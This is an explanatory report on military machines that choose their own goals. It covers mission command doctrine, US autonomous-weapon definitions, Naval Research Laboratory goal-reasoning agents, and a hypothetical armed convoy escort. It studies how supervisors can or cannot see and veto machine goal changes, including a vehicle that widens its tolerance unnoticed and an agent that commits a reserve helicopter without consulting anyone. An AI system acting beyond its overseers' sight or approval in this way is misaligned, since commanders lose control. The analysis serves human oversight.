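# Military machines that set their own goals: doctrine, law and human oversight

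## What it means for a military machine to set its own goals

Armed forces have long used machines that do part of their work without a person steering each step. A missile homes in on the aircraft a pilot chose, and an underwater vehicle surveys a stretch of seabed while out of contact with its base. With most such machines, a person sets the goal and software works out the details. In some systems, the software can also decide mid-mission that something else now needs doing. Public debate about military autonomy has mostly concerned a different power, choosing which people or things to attack. A commander can delegate either power without the other, and most policy covers only the choice of targets.

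### Goals, plans and constraints

A goal is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about, such as "the convoy is through the strait". The system does not have to want anything; a thermostat has a goal in the same sense. A subgoal is a goal that a system adopts because it serves a higher one, such as "the mines in the channel are located" in the convoy example. A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead to the goal. A constraint is a condition that rules out some ways of reaching the goal, such as an order to stay inside a patrol area or to fire only on an operator's command.

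Most research on automated planning takes the goal as given. The program receives a starting state, a goal state and a model of the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In this classical form, as Aha explains in *Goal Reasoning* (2018), the program does not monitor how the plan turns out and cannot change the goal. Goal reasoning, the branch of AI he surveys, studies agents that deliberate about their goals and select them. In this report, goal formation means that a machine creates, selects, reorders or drops goals while it operates.

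A machine has chosen a new task, rather than a new way to do its current one, if the state of affairs it is working towards has changed. A survey vehicle that steers around a fishing net has changed its plan but kept its goal. If it breaks off the survey to inspect an object on the seabed, it has a new goal. However, this distinction depends on how broadly the goal is described, since inspecting the object may be only a step towards making the channel safe, which is what the commander wanted all along. To understand how far a machine sets its own goals, one therefore has to ask which goals a person fixed, which subordinate goals the machine added, and whether it could also set aside a higher-level goal.

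Aha considers goal reasoning useful when an operator is not always on the line and designers cannot write down in advance the right goal for every situation the machine might meet, as is often the case in war. Otherwise, the operator can supply the goals or the machine can look them up.

### How commanders delegate to people

Armies faced this problem long before they had computers. The US Army's answer is mission command, the doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. The Army's manual, *Mission Command* (2019), traces the idea to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers realized that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and could respond faster if they had authority to act on what they saw.

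The commander's intent makes this workable. It is a statement of an operation's purpose and end state, the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. It should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Subordinates use it to decide what to aim for when the plan no longer fits, and it limits how far they may improvise.

Ulysses Grant's orders to William Sherman in the American Civil War, which the manual reprints, show the division of labour. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and to damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could reach. He wrote that he would not lay down a plan of campaign but would "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Sherman chose the subgoals. One was to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, which Grant had not spelled out but plainly wanted.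 Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible, which would have let him catch a misreading before the army marched.

The doctrine makes this kind of initiative a duty. Subordinates follow their orders until the orders no longer suit the situation. If there is time, they report the change and recommend a course of action. If they cannot reach their commander, or an opportunity is about to vanish, they must depart from the orders and act within their commander's intent, then report when they can. A subordinate who does this is forming goals in the full sense. However, the doctrine does not allow subordinates to choose a new end state. The lieutenant may abandon the bridge but must still pursue the purpose for which the colonel wanted it.

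Commanders extend this freedom on the basis of shared training, a shared understanding of purpose, and the law. In practice, training comes first. Commanders watch subordinates handle hard exercises and delegate more to those who have shown competence and judgment. Common schooling also lets them work with strangers, because a newly attached unit that learned the same doctrine gets a basic level of trust until it proves unworthy of it. To check that subordinates understand the purpose, commanders deliver their intent face to face where possible, so that subordinates can ask what a phrase means. The law supports both training and understanding. According to the U.S. Army, legal authority to enforce orders is one of the things that separate a commander from a manager. A soldier who ignores the intent can face punishment, and the commander has reason to supervise because he or she can delegate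 authority but not responsibility.

Mission command works less neatly in practice than in the manual. Before the 2019 edition appeared, General Stephen Townsend, then the Army's training chief, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", in remarks published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. Comparing machines with an ideal lieutenant would therefore overstate how well human lieutenants use mission command.

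What builds trust between commanders and subordinates carries over unevenly to machines. The strategy professor Ben Jensen told a symposium that mission command "really is a management of trust", according to C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019). The same article raised the question of whether autonomous machines pursue objectives as people would. Testing can partly replace shared training. Test results for one program apply to all identical copies of it, which is not true of two lieutenants, but the copies also share the same faults. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks proposed teaching combat leaders the basics of machine learning and recording how they make decisions so that engineers can refine the software.

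Whether these machines can understand purpose is disputed. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published by INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, states that such systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent and concludes that human command must remain able to intervene at every level. This claim will become less accurate as language models improve. But a system's correct paraphrase of a commander's written intent is weak evidence of how it will act when the situation no longer fits what was written, which is what commanders need to know. Punishment cannot deter a machine, so the law can only deter the people who build, approve and deploy it.

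### Two scales of delegation

US policy classifies weapons by a narrower criterion, whether an operator selects the targets. The Department of Defense (DoD) policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoD Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them with no further action by an operator. (The department has also been styled the Department of War since September 2025.) A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. A semi-autonomous weapon may still perform other tasks by itself, such as tracking targets, ranking those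 already selected and timing the shot.

Both definitions turn on who selects the target, and neither mentions goals. It helps, then, to keep two separate scales in view.

The target-selection scale starts with an operator who picks each target. At the next step, the operator picks a group and the weapon picks out individual targets within it. Then the weapon picks the targets while a supervisor can override it, and at the far end it picks them without supervision. The goal-formation scale starts with a machine whose goal is fixed before launch. The next machine switches among goals its operators listed, the one after that composes new subgoals under a commander's intent, and the last can reorder or drop the goals it received. Combining the extremes of the two scales gives four cases.

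| | Machine selects no targets | Machine selects targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal fixed before launch** | Homing missile | Radar-hunting loitering munition |
| **Machine forms goals during the mission** | Unarmed survey vehicle that retasks itself | Armed vessel that picks both its tasks and its targets |

A homing missile ranks low on both scales because an operator selects the target and the missile guides itself there. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. DoD treats these as semi-autonomous as long as crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's field of view.

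The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto targets it finds. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says this arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the US definition. No operator chooses the individual radar, but the Harpy cannot abandon its goal of destroying radars or adopt another, such as escorting a convoy.

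The survey vehicle is the reverse case. Aha and his colleagues installed a goal-reasoning agent on an uncrewed underwater vehicle. Such vehicles may go weeks without contact with their operators, and they have to cope with currents, nets and other vessels using poor sensors. The agent lets the vehicle drop one task and take up another by itself. The vehicle is unarmed, so it selects no targets and falls outside the directive.

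Public evidence is harder to find for the last case, in which one armed machine does both. The V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a radio link, but nothing in that description suggests it does more than pursue a fixed goal of attack. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon that was fully autonomous even in the sense of selecting its own targets. It did mention projects that could lead to one, including an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

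Other writers place autonomy on a single scale. In INSS's *Losing the Loop*, for instance, level 4 covers independent selection and execution within defined mission sets, and level 5 covers adaptive, self-directed action across complex environments. Such a scale is convenient for describing how the role of human judgment shrinks as machines improve, but it doesn't work well for comparing the Harpy with the survey vehicle, since each is far ahead of the other in one respect.

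A machine's place on either scale also depends on what its users permit. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can run a whole attack by itself under supervision. An operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. A force could restrict goal-setting in the same way, by letting the software propose a new task but requiring a person to accept it.

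### A patrol vessel and a convoy

In a hypothetical case, an armed uncrewed vessel is escorting merchant ships through a strait. Its commander, in a headquarters ashore, has ordered it to protect the convoy. The commander's intent is to keep the strait open to trade, and the desired end state is that every merchant ship gets through undamaged, with no more fighting than the convoy's safety requires. Halfway along, the vessel's radar picks up four fast boats without transponders heading from the coast towards the convoy. They might belong to smugglers, fishermen, a local coastguard or attackers.

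The vessel has five options, each corresponding to a subgoal. It can investigate what the boats are, warn them to keep clear, move between them and the merchant ships, call for help from a crewed warship or a helicopter, or use force to stop the boats.

Only the last involves selecting a target. Suppose the commander reserves that decision for a watch officer ashore and leaves the other four to the software. In US terms the vessel is then a semi-autonomous weapon, about as restricted as a homing missile, but it still has wide freedom over what happens next. If it goes to investigate, it leaves one side of the convoy unprotected. If it moves in close, a nervous coastguard crew may mistake its approach for an attack. Say it investigates, the boats scatter, and two of them turn towards the merchant ships. The watch officer now gets a request to fire and has one minute to answer. A human will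 select the target, as the definition requires, but the vessel's choice of task did much to create the situation in which firing looked necessary. The scales are defined independently, but in operation a choice of goal can largely determine a later choice of target.

### Why armed forces want to delegate goals

Nearly every reason the manual gives for trusting lieutenants also appears in the military case for machines that form goals. Lieutenants must act alone when they cannot reach the commander or when time is short, and no commander can keep up with every decision combat demands.

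The strongest case for letting a machine set its own goals is the loss of communications. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay on QOSHE, a site that collects opinion columns, reports that electronic warfare is cutting the links between operators and their machines in eastern Ukraine. Underwater, there may be no link to begin with. A fixed rule for lost contact, such as returning to base, is enough for many missions. But a patrol vessel escorting a convoy would abandon it as soon as an enemy began jamming, and enemies would soon learn to use jamming for that purpose.

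Speed is the reason officials give most readily. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance issued in October, attributes the need to decide and strike faster to constant observation and more lethal weapons, which leave commanders less time. Speed is a better argument for letting machines select targets than for letting them set goals. A missile defence that waits for a person may fire too late. But a boat at 40 knots takes twelve minutes to cover eight nautical miles, which gives a watch officer with a working link time to choose between a warning and a closer look. If the link is poor, or many such choices arrive at once, the officer runs out of time.

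The remaining issue is the shortage of operators. Anduril advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems under one person's command, and the U.S. Army wants robotic and autonomous systems to reach its formations "at scale". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for making the plan more definite, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

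Advocates say a commander can let a machine set its own goals, and so give up control, without giving up command. In The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield*, the commander does this by assigning the machine a framework of authority and delegating control to it. This separation fits poorly with U.S. Army doctrine, which holds that "effective command is impossible without control". In that doctrine, control includes the flow of information that lets a commander notice trouble and redirect a unit. Delegating goals because there are too few operators strains that flow. An officer overseeing one patrol vessel can follow its choice of tasks and object, but an officer overseeing thirty will see most choices only after the vessels have acted on them. Unlike jamming, the ratio of vessels to officers results from the force's own decisions about how many vessels to buy and how many people to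 train.

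## How an autonomous vehicle chooses and changes goals

The way an autonomous vehicle's software chooses a task partly determines how much of that choice an officer can see. Some designs use explicit goals, each stored as an entry in a data structure that a person could read, delay or delete. In others, nothing inside the machine corresponds to a single goal. Much of the published military research on explicit goals comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), where Aha's group built agents for underwater vehicles, aircraft and ground robots. Many of these agents use some form of goal-driven autonomy, a model of goal reasoning in which a mismatch between expected and observed events triggers a new goal.

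### The goal-driven autonomy cycle

The cycle starts with ordinary planning, in which the planner uses a model *M* of the environment, the current state *s* and a goal *g* to produce a plan π. It also produces a list of expectations χ, which describe what the vehicle should observe after each action. While the vehicle carries out the plan, the agent compares observations with expectations, and a mismatch triggers the remaining steps. The table follows Aha's account, where *P* is the set of pending goals.

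| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | *M*, *s*, *g* | plan π and expectations χ |
| Discrepancy detection | observed state, the current expectation in χ | discrepancy *d*, or nothing |
| Explanation | states before and after the action, *d* | explanation *e* |
| Goal formulation | *d*, *e*, current state | new goal *g′* |
| Goal management | *P*, *g′* | updated *P* and the next goal *g* for the planner |

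Currents always push an underwater vehicle slightly off course, so an exact comparison with the plan would flag a discrepancy at almost every step. NRL's underwater planner therefore attaches a range of acceptable values to each action. Wide ranges reduce false alarms but also hide small departures that matter.

The explanation step infers a possible cause from an observation. For example, an unexpected noise might come from a passing ship. Several causes usually fit, so the explanation is a guess, and the new goal depends on it. Goal formulation then uses the explanation to choose a state to aim for, and goal management ranks this new goal against the other pending goals. The old goal can stay pending, so the vehicle can return to its survey after the interruption.

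The model does not include particular algorithms for these steps, so two vehicles that both use goal-driven autonomy could respond to the same noise in opposite ways.

An agent can also respond to a surprise by keeping its goal and repairing its plan, which is often enough. In a 2013 workshop collection that Aha co-edited, Robert Bobrow and three colleagues showed how this can fail. Their simulated car hits a patch of ice in the middle of a turn. One version of the program keeps the goal of following the route and turns the wheel further, and the car slides into a building. The other version responds to the loss of traction by suspending the route goal and activating a standing goal of regaining control, which its designers had supplied in advance. The car steers in the direction it is moving, brakes, overshoots the junction and then plans a new route.

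### ARTUE, and what removing its parts proved

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced the goal-driven autonomy model and an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010). They tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a training simulator for naval officers. Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues had been adapting the simulator for research on intelligent agents, as described in *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (2009).

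ARTUE controlled a navy ship in three scenarios. In one, it was identifying nearby ships when a hidden submarine attacked, which added the goals of identifying and destroying the submarine. In another, it was carrying cargo when a severe storm began, and it had to find shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In the third, it hunted a submarine that laid mines, which it also had to sweep. ARTUE performed well, but it did worse when Molineaux and colleagues removed components, and they concluded that every component was necessary.

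In a longer study, *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*, Klenk, Molineaux and Aha (2012) compared the agent with two simpler ones. One kept its first plan, and the other replanned but kept its original goal. The agent that could change its goals performed better than both.

These results show that ARTUE needed its parts, but a different design might do the same task without them. McKenney and Ruml (2023) argue in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* that a good enough planner makes a separate goal-reasoning module unnecessary. An engine stops when someone removes its carburettor, they note, but fuel injection or an electric motor might have done the job better.

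In their own test, a navy ship on a seven-by-seven grid had to protect four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines. The ship's software had a list of penalties instead of a list of goals: 1 for each move, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship, 80 for the loss of one, 10 for a hit on the navy ship and 40 for its loss. Before each move, the software sampled possible worlds with submarines in different places, worked out the best plan for each and took the action with the lowest average penalty. Across 200 random worlds, this method incurred lower penalties than a fixed patrol or a patrol that moved towards the last attack. Only a planner that could see the submarines did better. The ship also began patrolling, although no one had programmed it to.

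McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE on their grid. Their fixed and reactive patrols resemble the simple agents that ARTUE had also beaten, so the experiment shows that behaviour that looks like goal formation can arise without a goal-formation module, but not which design is better. The grid was also tiny, and the planner had no time limit.

*Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017), an earlier paper in the same line of research, gives a stronger reason to doubt goal-driven autonomy, which is that the cycle responds only after something goes wrong. In an escort scenario that Klenk and colleagues had used, the enemy's position is unknown until it attacks, and by then it is too late to send a defender. Paredes and Ruml built a similar scenario, and their planner sent the defender along before the enemy appeared because an enemy was on the route in many of the possible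 situations it sampled. However, their planner had an accurate model of how the enemy moved, which a real escort would lack.

The planner is elegant, but it makes the ship harder to supervise. Software can display ARTUE's goal of destroying the submarine before the ship acts on it, but the patrol on McKenney and Ruml's grid doesn't exist as an item that could be displayed in this way. An officer could inspect the cost list, which rates the navy ship at half the value of a cargo ship and so implies that the navy ship should sometimes sacrifice itself, but would still have to work out what behaviour those numbers will produce.

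### Trials in the water and in simulated air combat

NRL adapted ARTUE to run on an Iver2, a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle with a top speed of about two metres per second. The vehicle had three goals: reach the edge of a survey area, complete the kind of survey done before mine clearance, and return to its launch point. The Navy had reason to care about the return, because in 2010 it lost four underwater vehicles, worth a million dollars in total, during a training exercise and found them only after an intense search.

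During the survey, a surface vessel crossed the area. It produced only engine noise in some runs, but in others it also sent out active sonar pings, which the designers treated as a sign that it was hunting the survey vehicle. The agent registered the noise as a discrepancy and explained it as a vessel within range. No rule attached a goal to that explanation, so the survey continued. When the agent detected a ping, it explained it as a hostile vessel nearby, and a rule then produced a high-priority goal of reaching a designated safe point. Once the pings stopped, the agent inferred that the hostile vessel had left, and it resumed the survey.

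The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated runs and in all six runs in Chesapeake Bay, three of which included a hostile vessel. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), who reported the at-sea tests, call the work preliminary. The surface vessel was simulated even in the bay runs, and the sea was calm. The trials show that the whole cycle can run aboard a small vehicle with very little computing power. They provide little evidence about whether the vehicle can tell a hostile vessel from a harmless one, because the designers had decided in advance what would count as hostile. Under their rules, a friendly ship using active sonar would also have driven the vehicle off, and a hostile one could have lured it back by turning its sonar off.

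NRL's air-combat agent, the Tactical Battle Manager, flies uncrewed wingmen alongside a human pilot in simulated battles at ranges of over 100 kilometres. Its designers gave it "desires", such as staying safe or disrupting enemy movements. Each desire is a function that scores the current situation between 0 and 1, and a goal is a set of preferred scores. The agent changes its goal when the pilot orders it to, when it has achieved the current goal, when it predicts failure or when a better opportunity turns up.

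The Tactical Battle Manager won 165 and lost 5 of 200 four-against-four battles against RIPR, an agent designed with the help of former fighter pilots. It won 127 battles and lost 50 against a version of itself with simplified components. It changed goals about five times as often with its full discrepancy detector as with a basic one that detected only incoming missiles. Fighter pilots who led wingmen controlled by the Tactical Battle Manager in the simulator said that it reduced their workload.

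The win rate probably overstates the agent's ability. The agent forecast the outcome of each candidate plan with the same simulation software that ran the battle, so its forecasts modeled the physics more accurately than any forecast of a real battle would. Its reasons for changing goals matter more here. It changed goals most often because its expectations were broken, and next most often because it could switch to a more promising target. In such an agent, a change of goal can be a choice of target, so a rule that restricts only one of them would be hard to apply.

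### The life cycle of a goal

Goal-driven autonomy has no explicit way to represent the conditions attached to a goal, or to suspend or revise a goal whose plan has become impossible. NRL developed the goal lifecycle to address these problems. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues) describes the lifecycle as a series of refinements. A goal initially allows every possible way of achieving it, and at each stage the agent adds constraints or makes choices until one course of action remains.

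The agent stores each goal as a record with four parts, *N* = (*C*, *X*, *x*, *o*). *C* is the set of constraints, *X* the set of possible ways to achieve the goal, *x* the way currently chosen, and *o* the stage the goal has reached. Roberts and colleagues do not specify who approves a move from one stage to the next. Each move is a separate decision in the software, so designers could require a person's approval for any of them.

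| Stage | What the agent does | What a person could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Formulated | Creates the goal and its first constraints | Whether the machine may have this goal at all |
| Selected | Takes the goal up for active pursuit | Whether it should displace the current task |
| Expanded | Generates possible plans | Which kinds of plan to rule out |
| Committed | Picks one plan | Whether its risks are acceptable |
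| Dispatched | Starts carrying it out | When to release it, or whether to abort |
| Evaluated | Assesses an unexpected event | Whether to continue, repair, postpone or replace the goal |
| Finished or dropped | Closes the record | Whether the goal is achieved, or may lapse |

Selection and commitment seem the most useful points for a veto. At selection, an officer can stop a bad idea before the machine spends time on it, but has no plan yet to show what the idea involves. At commitment, the officer can review a plan and its expectations, but has less time. An officer who is out of contact can't veto at either point and must rely on the vehicle's constraints. Within *C*, Roberts and colleagues distinguish constraints that an operator or another process gives the agent from those the agent adds as it goes. The vehicle must always satisfy a hard constraint, while a soft one is a preference.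 A hard constraint that the commander sets before launch works as a veto in advance, provided the commander foresaw the case.

A supervisor who approves the vehicle's goals would still miss some important changes. Roberts and colleagues describe a vehicle that a current is pushing off its preferred path. It can repair its plan, plan again from scratch, postpone the goal or replace it. It can also widen the range of deviation it treats as normal and then ignore anything within that range. Because this leaves the goal unchanged, a supervisor who watches only for new goals would not notice it.

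An NRL program called GRIM shows what a supervisor might watch. It managed two simulated vehicles that had to search an airport and two office buildings after a disaster, find an important official and set up communications. GRIM measured progress on each search goal by the length of the search pattern still to cover, and plotted this against an expected curve and a worst-case curve. When progress reached the worst-case curve, the program re-examined the goal and adjusted it, made a new plan or dropped it. In simulated tests, the vehicles completed more goals when GRIM could adjust them. One curve per goal is easy to follow, but Aha acknowledges that the measure was crude, because the length of a search pattern only approximates how much remains unknown.

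### Adding up costs and risks

Neither the lifecycle nor the basic cycle requires an agent to estimate how a new goal will affect the rest of the mission. The underwater agent took the goal with the highest priority, so it could break off to investigate a ship without estimating whether its battery would still last for the survey.

In *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) had the vehicle choose a sequence of goals instead of only the next one. Each task *T* has a reward *r(T)* and several costs *cᵢ(T)*, such as time and risk, and each cost has a budget *Bᵢ*. The agent looks for the set and order of tasks that maximizes the total reward Σ*r(T)* while keeping each total cost Σ*cᵢ(T)* below *Bᵢ*. Costs depend on when the vehicle does a task. For example, a survey is riskier if a ferry will cross the area halfway through it. Finding the best sequence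 is computationally hard, so the agent uses the best one its search method can find in the time available.

Wilson and Aha tested four search methods on a simulated mine hunt in Boston Harbor. Two underwater vehicles had four hours to survey three regions and scan any objects they found, while two surface vessels moved through the area. A vehicle incurred risk points when it came within 150 metres of a surface vessel, at a rate that rose to 100 per second at zero distance. The risk budget was 1,000 points. The vehicles could also wait for a ship to pass, which earned nothing, or surface to send their operators a message.

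The agent that planned once and never revised its plan collected the most reward but exceeded the risk budget. Of the four goal-reasoning agents, only one kept its average risk within the budget, and its reward was the second-lowest of all the agents tested. These are averages over five runs in a simulation that gave the vehicles every ship's exact position, so the ranking of the search methods deserves little weight, but the overruns are more informative. All the agents had the same budget, and most exceeded it because it limited only the risk in their plans, and the ships kept moving after the plans were made. A commander who sets a risk limit for such a vehicle would need to know whether it applies to planned risk or actual risk.

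### Where the knowledge about goals comes from

In most of these systems, people wrote the goals in advance. TacAir-Soar, a 1990s program that flew simulated military aircraft, had a hierarchy of goals encoding doctrine, missions and tactics, along with rules for handling interruptions. ARTUE used hand-written rules to map explanations to goals, each with a fixed level of urgency. The underwater agent worked in much the same way. On the scale from the previous section, these machines are close to the level where a machine switches among goals that people listed. This makes them predictable, but they can't respond sensibly to situations that nobody anticipated.

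An expert can also teach an agent which goals suit which situations. T-ARTUE, a later version of ARTUE, chose goals by comparing the situation with stored cases, and it added new cases through interactive learning. Such an agent can learn judgments that experts find hard to put into rules, but it needs access to an expert. Wilson and Aha left learning out of their underwater agent, which has no contact with its operator during a mission.

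The third main source is utility functions, such as the Tactical Battle Manager's desires and the rewards and costs in the Boston Harbor model. The designer assigns a value to various outcomes, and the agent uses those values to compare goals. This covers more situations than a list of rules does, but it expresses the commander's priorities as numbers.

A robot that accompanies soldiers can instead choose its goals by inferring what they are trying to do. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie et al., 2015) describes an agent designed to go with a squad on surveillance missions, where soldiers under fire have no time to type in a new task. Its five components work in sequence. A language component interprets what soldiers shout, so that "Enemy sniper" becomes the statement that someone outside the team is holding a sniper rifle. An explanation component works out which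 actions would account for what the robot has observed, adding or removing hypothetical events until no contradictions remain. A plan recognizer compares those actions with a library of known plans to infer what the squad is trying to do. The last two components select a goal that fits the squad's and plan how to achieve it.

Gillespie and colleagues present a worked case as an initial proof of concept, which does not show how often the robot would read a squad correctly. The design is weak when a squad does something new, because the recognizer returns the best match from its library of plans, and that match will be wrong. The robot would then pursue a goal that no soldier has or gave it. Supervising such systems includes tracking where a goal came from and deciding whether a machine should ever refuse an order.

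In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually adjusts its policy, the function that maps observations to actions, to collect more reward over time. It has no list of goals. Suppose engineers train a patrol vessel this way in simulation and reward it for every merchant ship that arrives. It may learn to approach unknown boats early because doing so tended to increase its reward. In effect, it has the subgoal of identifying them. But the policy is typically a very large set of numbers, with no entry labelled "identify the boats". Researchers can only infer the subgoal, either by varying the situation and seeing how the behaviour changes or by looking for patterns inside the network that predict the behaviour. Because the subgoal is not written down anywhere, a watch officer can approve or veto only the next action.

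The two approaches can be combined. Ulit Jaidee, Héctor Muñoz-Avila and Aha used reinforcement learning to choose among explicit goals for each type of unit in a strategy game. An observer can see which goal such an agent has chosen, but the reason for the choice lies in learned values. Even with hand-written rules, the agent may choose a goal based on a wrong explanation of events. If a screen shows "Reach the safe point", the officer knows where the vehicle is going but not whether anything was hunting it.

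### One cycle aboard the patrol vessel

The convoy escort from the previous section shows how much can depend on a utility function. All the numbers in this example are invented. The vessel's plan π is to hold station on the coastal side of the convoy, and its expectation in χ is that no unidentified craft will approach the merchant ships. The four fast boats that appear on its radar are the discrepancy *d*. Radar alone is not enough to distinguish fishermen from attackers, so the explanation *e* is "unidentified, possibly hostile".

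Goal formulation produces five candidate goals. The software immediately rejects one, disabling the boats, because the commander has reserved the use of force for the watch officer. The other four are scored from 0 to 1 on three criteria: how well they protect the convoy, how much they reveal about the boats, and how well they avoid provoking anyone. A goal's utility is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion. The last three columns show the utilities under different weights, in the order protection, information and restraint.

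| Candidate goal | Protection | Information | Restraint | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.20 / 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boats are identified | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.590 | **0.615** | 0.580 |
| The boats have received a warning | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.530 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| The vessel is between the boats and the convoy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | **0.620** | 0.590 | 0.580 |
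| A crewed warship is on its way | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.520 | **0.640** |

With the first set of weights, the vessel moves between the boats and the merchant ships. If the designer shifts just 0.05 of weight from protection to information, the vessel leaves its station to investigate the boats. If restraint has the same weight as protection, the vessel calls for help. Its choice is as sensitive to the scores as to the weights. Under the first set of weights, raising the protection score for identifying the boats from 0.40 to 0.47 would also make the vessel investigate them.

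The goal manager now moves "hold station" to the pending set and passes the selected goal to the planner. The planner returns a new plan with new expectations, for instance that the boats will turn away. If two of them head for the merchant ships instead, the cycle starts again, with the vessel in a different place and less time left.

An officer could defend any of the three choices as faithful to the commander's intent, which does not specify whether protection should have a weight of 0.50 or 0.45. An engineer has to pick a figure, perhaps years before the mission and without knowing that it will determine where an armed vessel goes. The software does show how close the decision was. Under the first set of weights, the top two goals are 0.03 apart. A designer could program the vessel to consult the watch officer whenever the gap is that small and the link is working.

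### What has left the laboratory

The published accounts of these NRL agents describe research systems, and none reports that a navy or army put one into service. In 2013 Aha and his co-editors wrote that goal reasoning had no mature applications in uncrewed vehicles or decision aids, and five years later he still counted few applications. The underwater agent advanced furthest, running aboard a real vehicle. The reported work on ARTUE, the Tactical Battle Manager, GRIM and the Boston Harbor model was done in simulation, and the squad member was a proof of concept. Armed forces do not publish everything they field, so these findings cover only the open literature.

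Research has continued in 2026, much of it civilian. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) places goal-driven autonomy among methods that change the goal of a planning problem. It notes that the work it reviews in that tradition does not explicitly compare several alternative goals by their consequences. In its example, a delivery truck uses more fuel than expected. The truck might deliver only one of its two packages or unload both somewhere else, and a military truck making a similar choice would be deciding which part of its orders to abandon.

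*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates transient goals, which arise from the situation and last until the agent achieves or abandons them, from invariant goals, such as safety conditions that must hold throughout. The patrol vessel's new position would be a transient goal, and the ban on firing without permission would be an invariant one. This division would let a commander leave the transient goals to the machine and keep control of the invariant ones.

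According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), current AI systems remain mostly reactive in forming goals, because prompts, preset objectives or reward functions drive what they do. That is a fair description of their highest-level goals, but they already add and revise lower-level goals of their own. In *NavHarness* (2026), a system that navigates by sight from written instructions, one component sets a local goal and specifies the visual evidence that would show the goal has been reached. If the agent is looking for a yellow chair and comes upon an unexpected staircase, that component sets a corrective goal of returning to the corridor. The original instruction limits what the new goal can be, and the system keeps track of the unfinished part of the route. This process resembles the goal-driven autonomy cycle, but uses written instructions instead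 of the formal goal that NRL's planners required.

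## Language models that plan missions and assign weapons

The Naval Research Laboratory's planning software needed each goal in a formal notation, so someone had to translate the commander's intent before the mission began. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies to new text, can work from the commander's own words. If engineers connect it to software that commands vehicles, it can break a paragraph of orders into objectives, tasks and assignments that nobody listed beforehand.

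### From an order to assignments

Military staffs begin planning with mission analysis, and automated planners do the same. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design for software that drafts courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to its commander. Mission analysis starts with the higher unit's order, which normally contains the specified tasks and the intent of the commanders one and two levels up. Text analysis can extract both. The planner must then use judgment to derive the unit's own objective and its inferred tasks, which the mission requires but the order does not state. Software that infers a task has formed a goal, and a mistake in that inference is likely to spoil the courses of action that follow.

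A language-model agent is a language model with tools, a memory and a loop that runs it repeatedly. According to the philosopher Jovana Davidovic in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the model takes in the situation and the operator's intent, plans steps, and uses tools such as databases or sensors. It then checks the results and repeats the process until it assesses that the goal has been achieved.

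Suppose the convoy's commander now has two surveillance drones and a helicopter as well as the patrol vessel, and puts such an agent in charge of the whole escort. The table shows a made-up example of one pass through the loop.

| Step | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Every merchant ship gets through undamaged, with no more fighting than necessary | Commander |
| Objective | Unknown boats are identified before they come within five miles of the convoy | Agent |
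| Tasks | Watch the fishing harbour; inspect any boat that leaves at speed; guard the coastal side | Agent |
| Assignments | First drone to the harbour, second drone above the convoy, vessel on station, helicopter in reserve | Agent |
| Revision | The first drone loses its link, so the helicopter takes over at the harbour | Agent |

The commander never mentioned five miles or a harbour. Both are reasonable guesses at what the intent requires, but the last step sends a crewed aircraft close to a foreign coast and uses up the reserve, which a staff officer might have wanted to discuss first.

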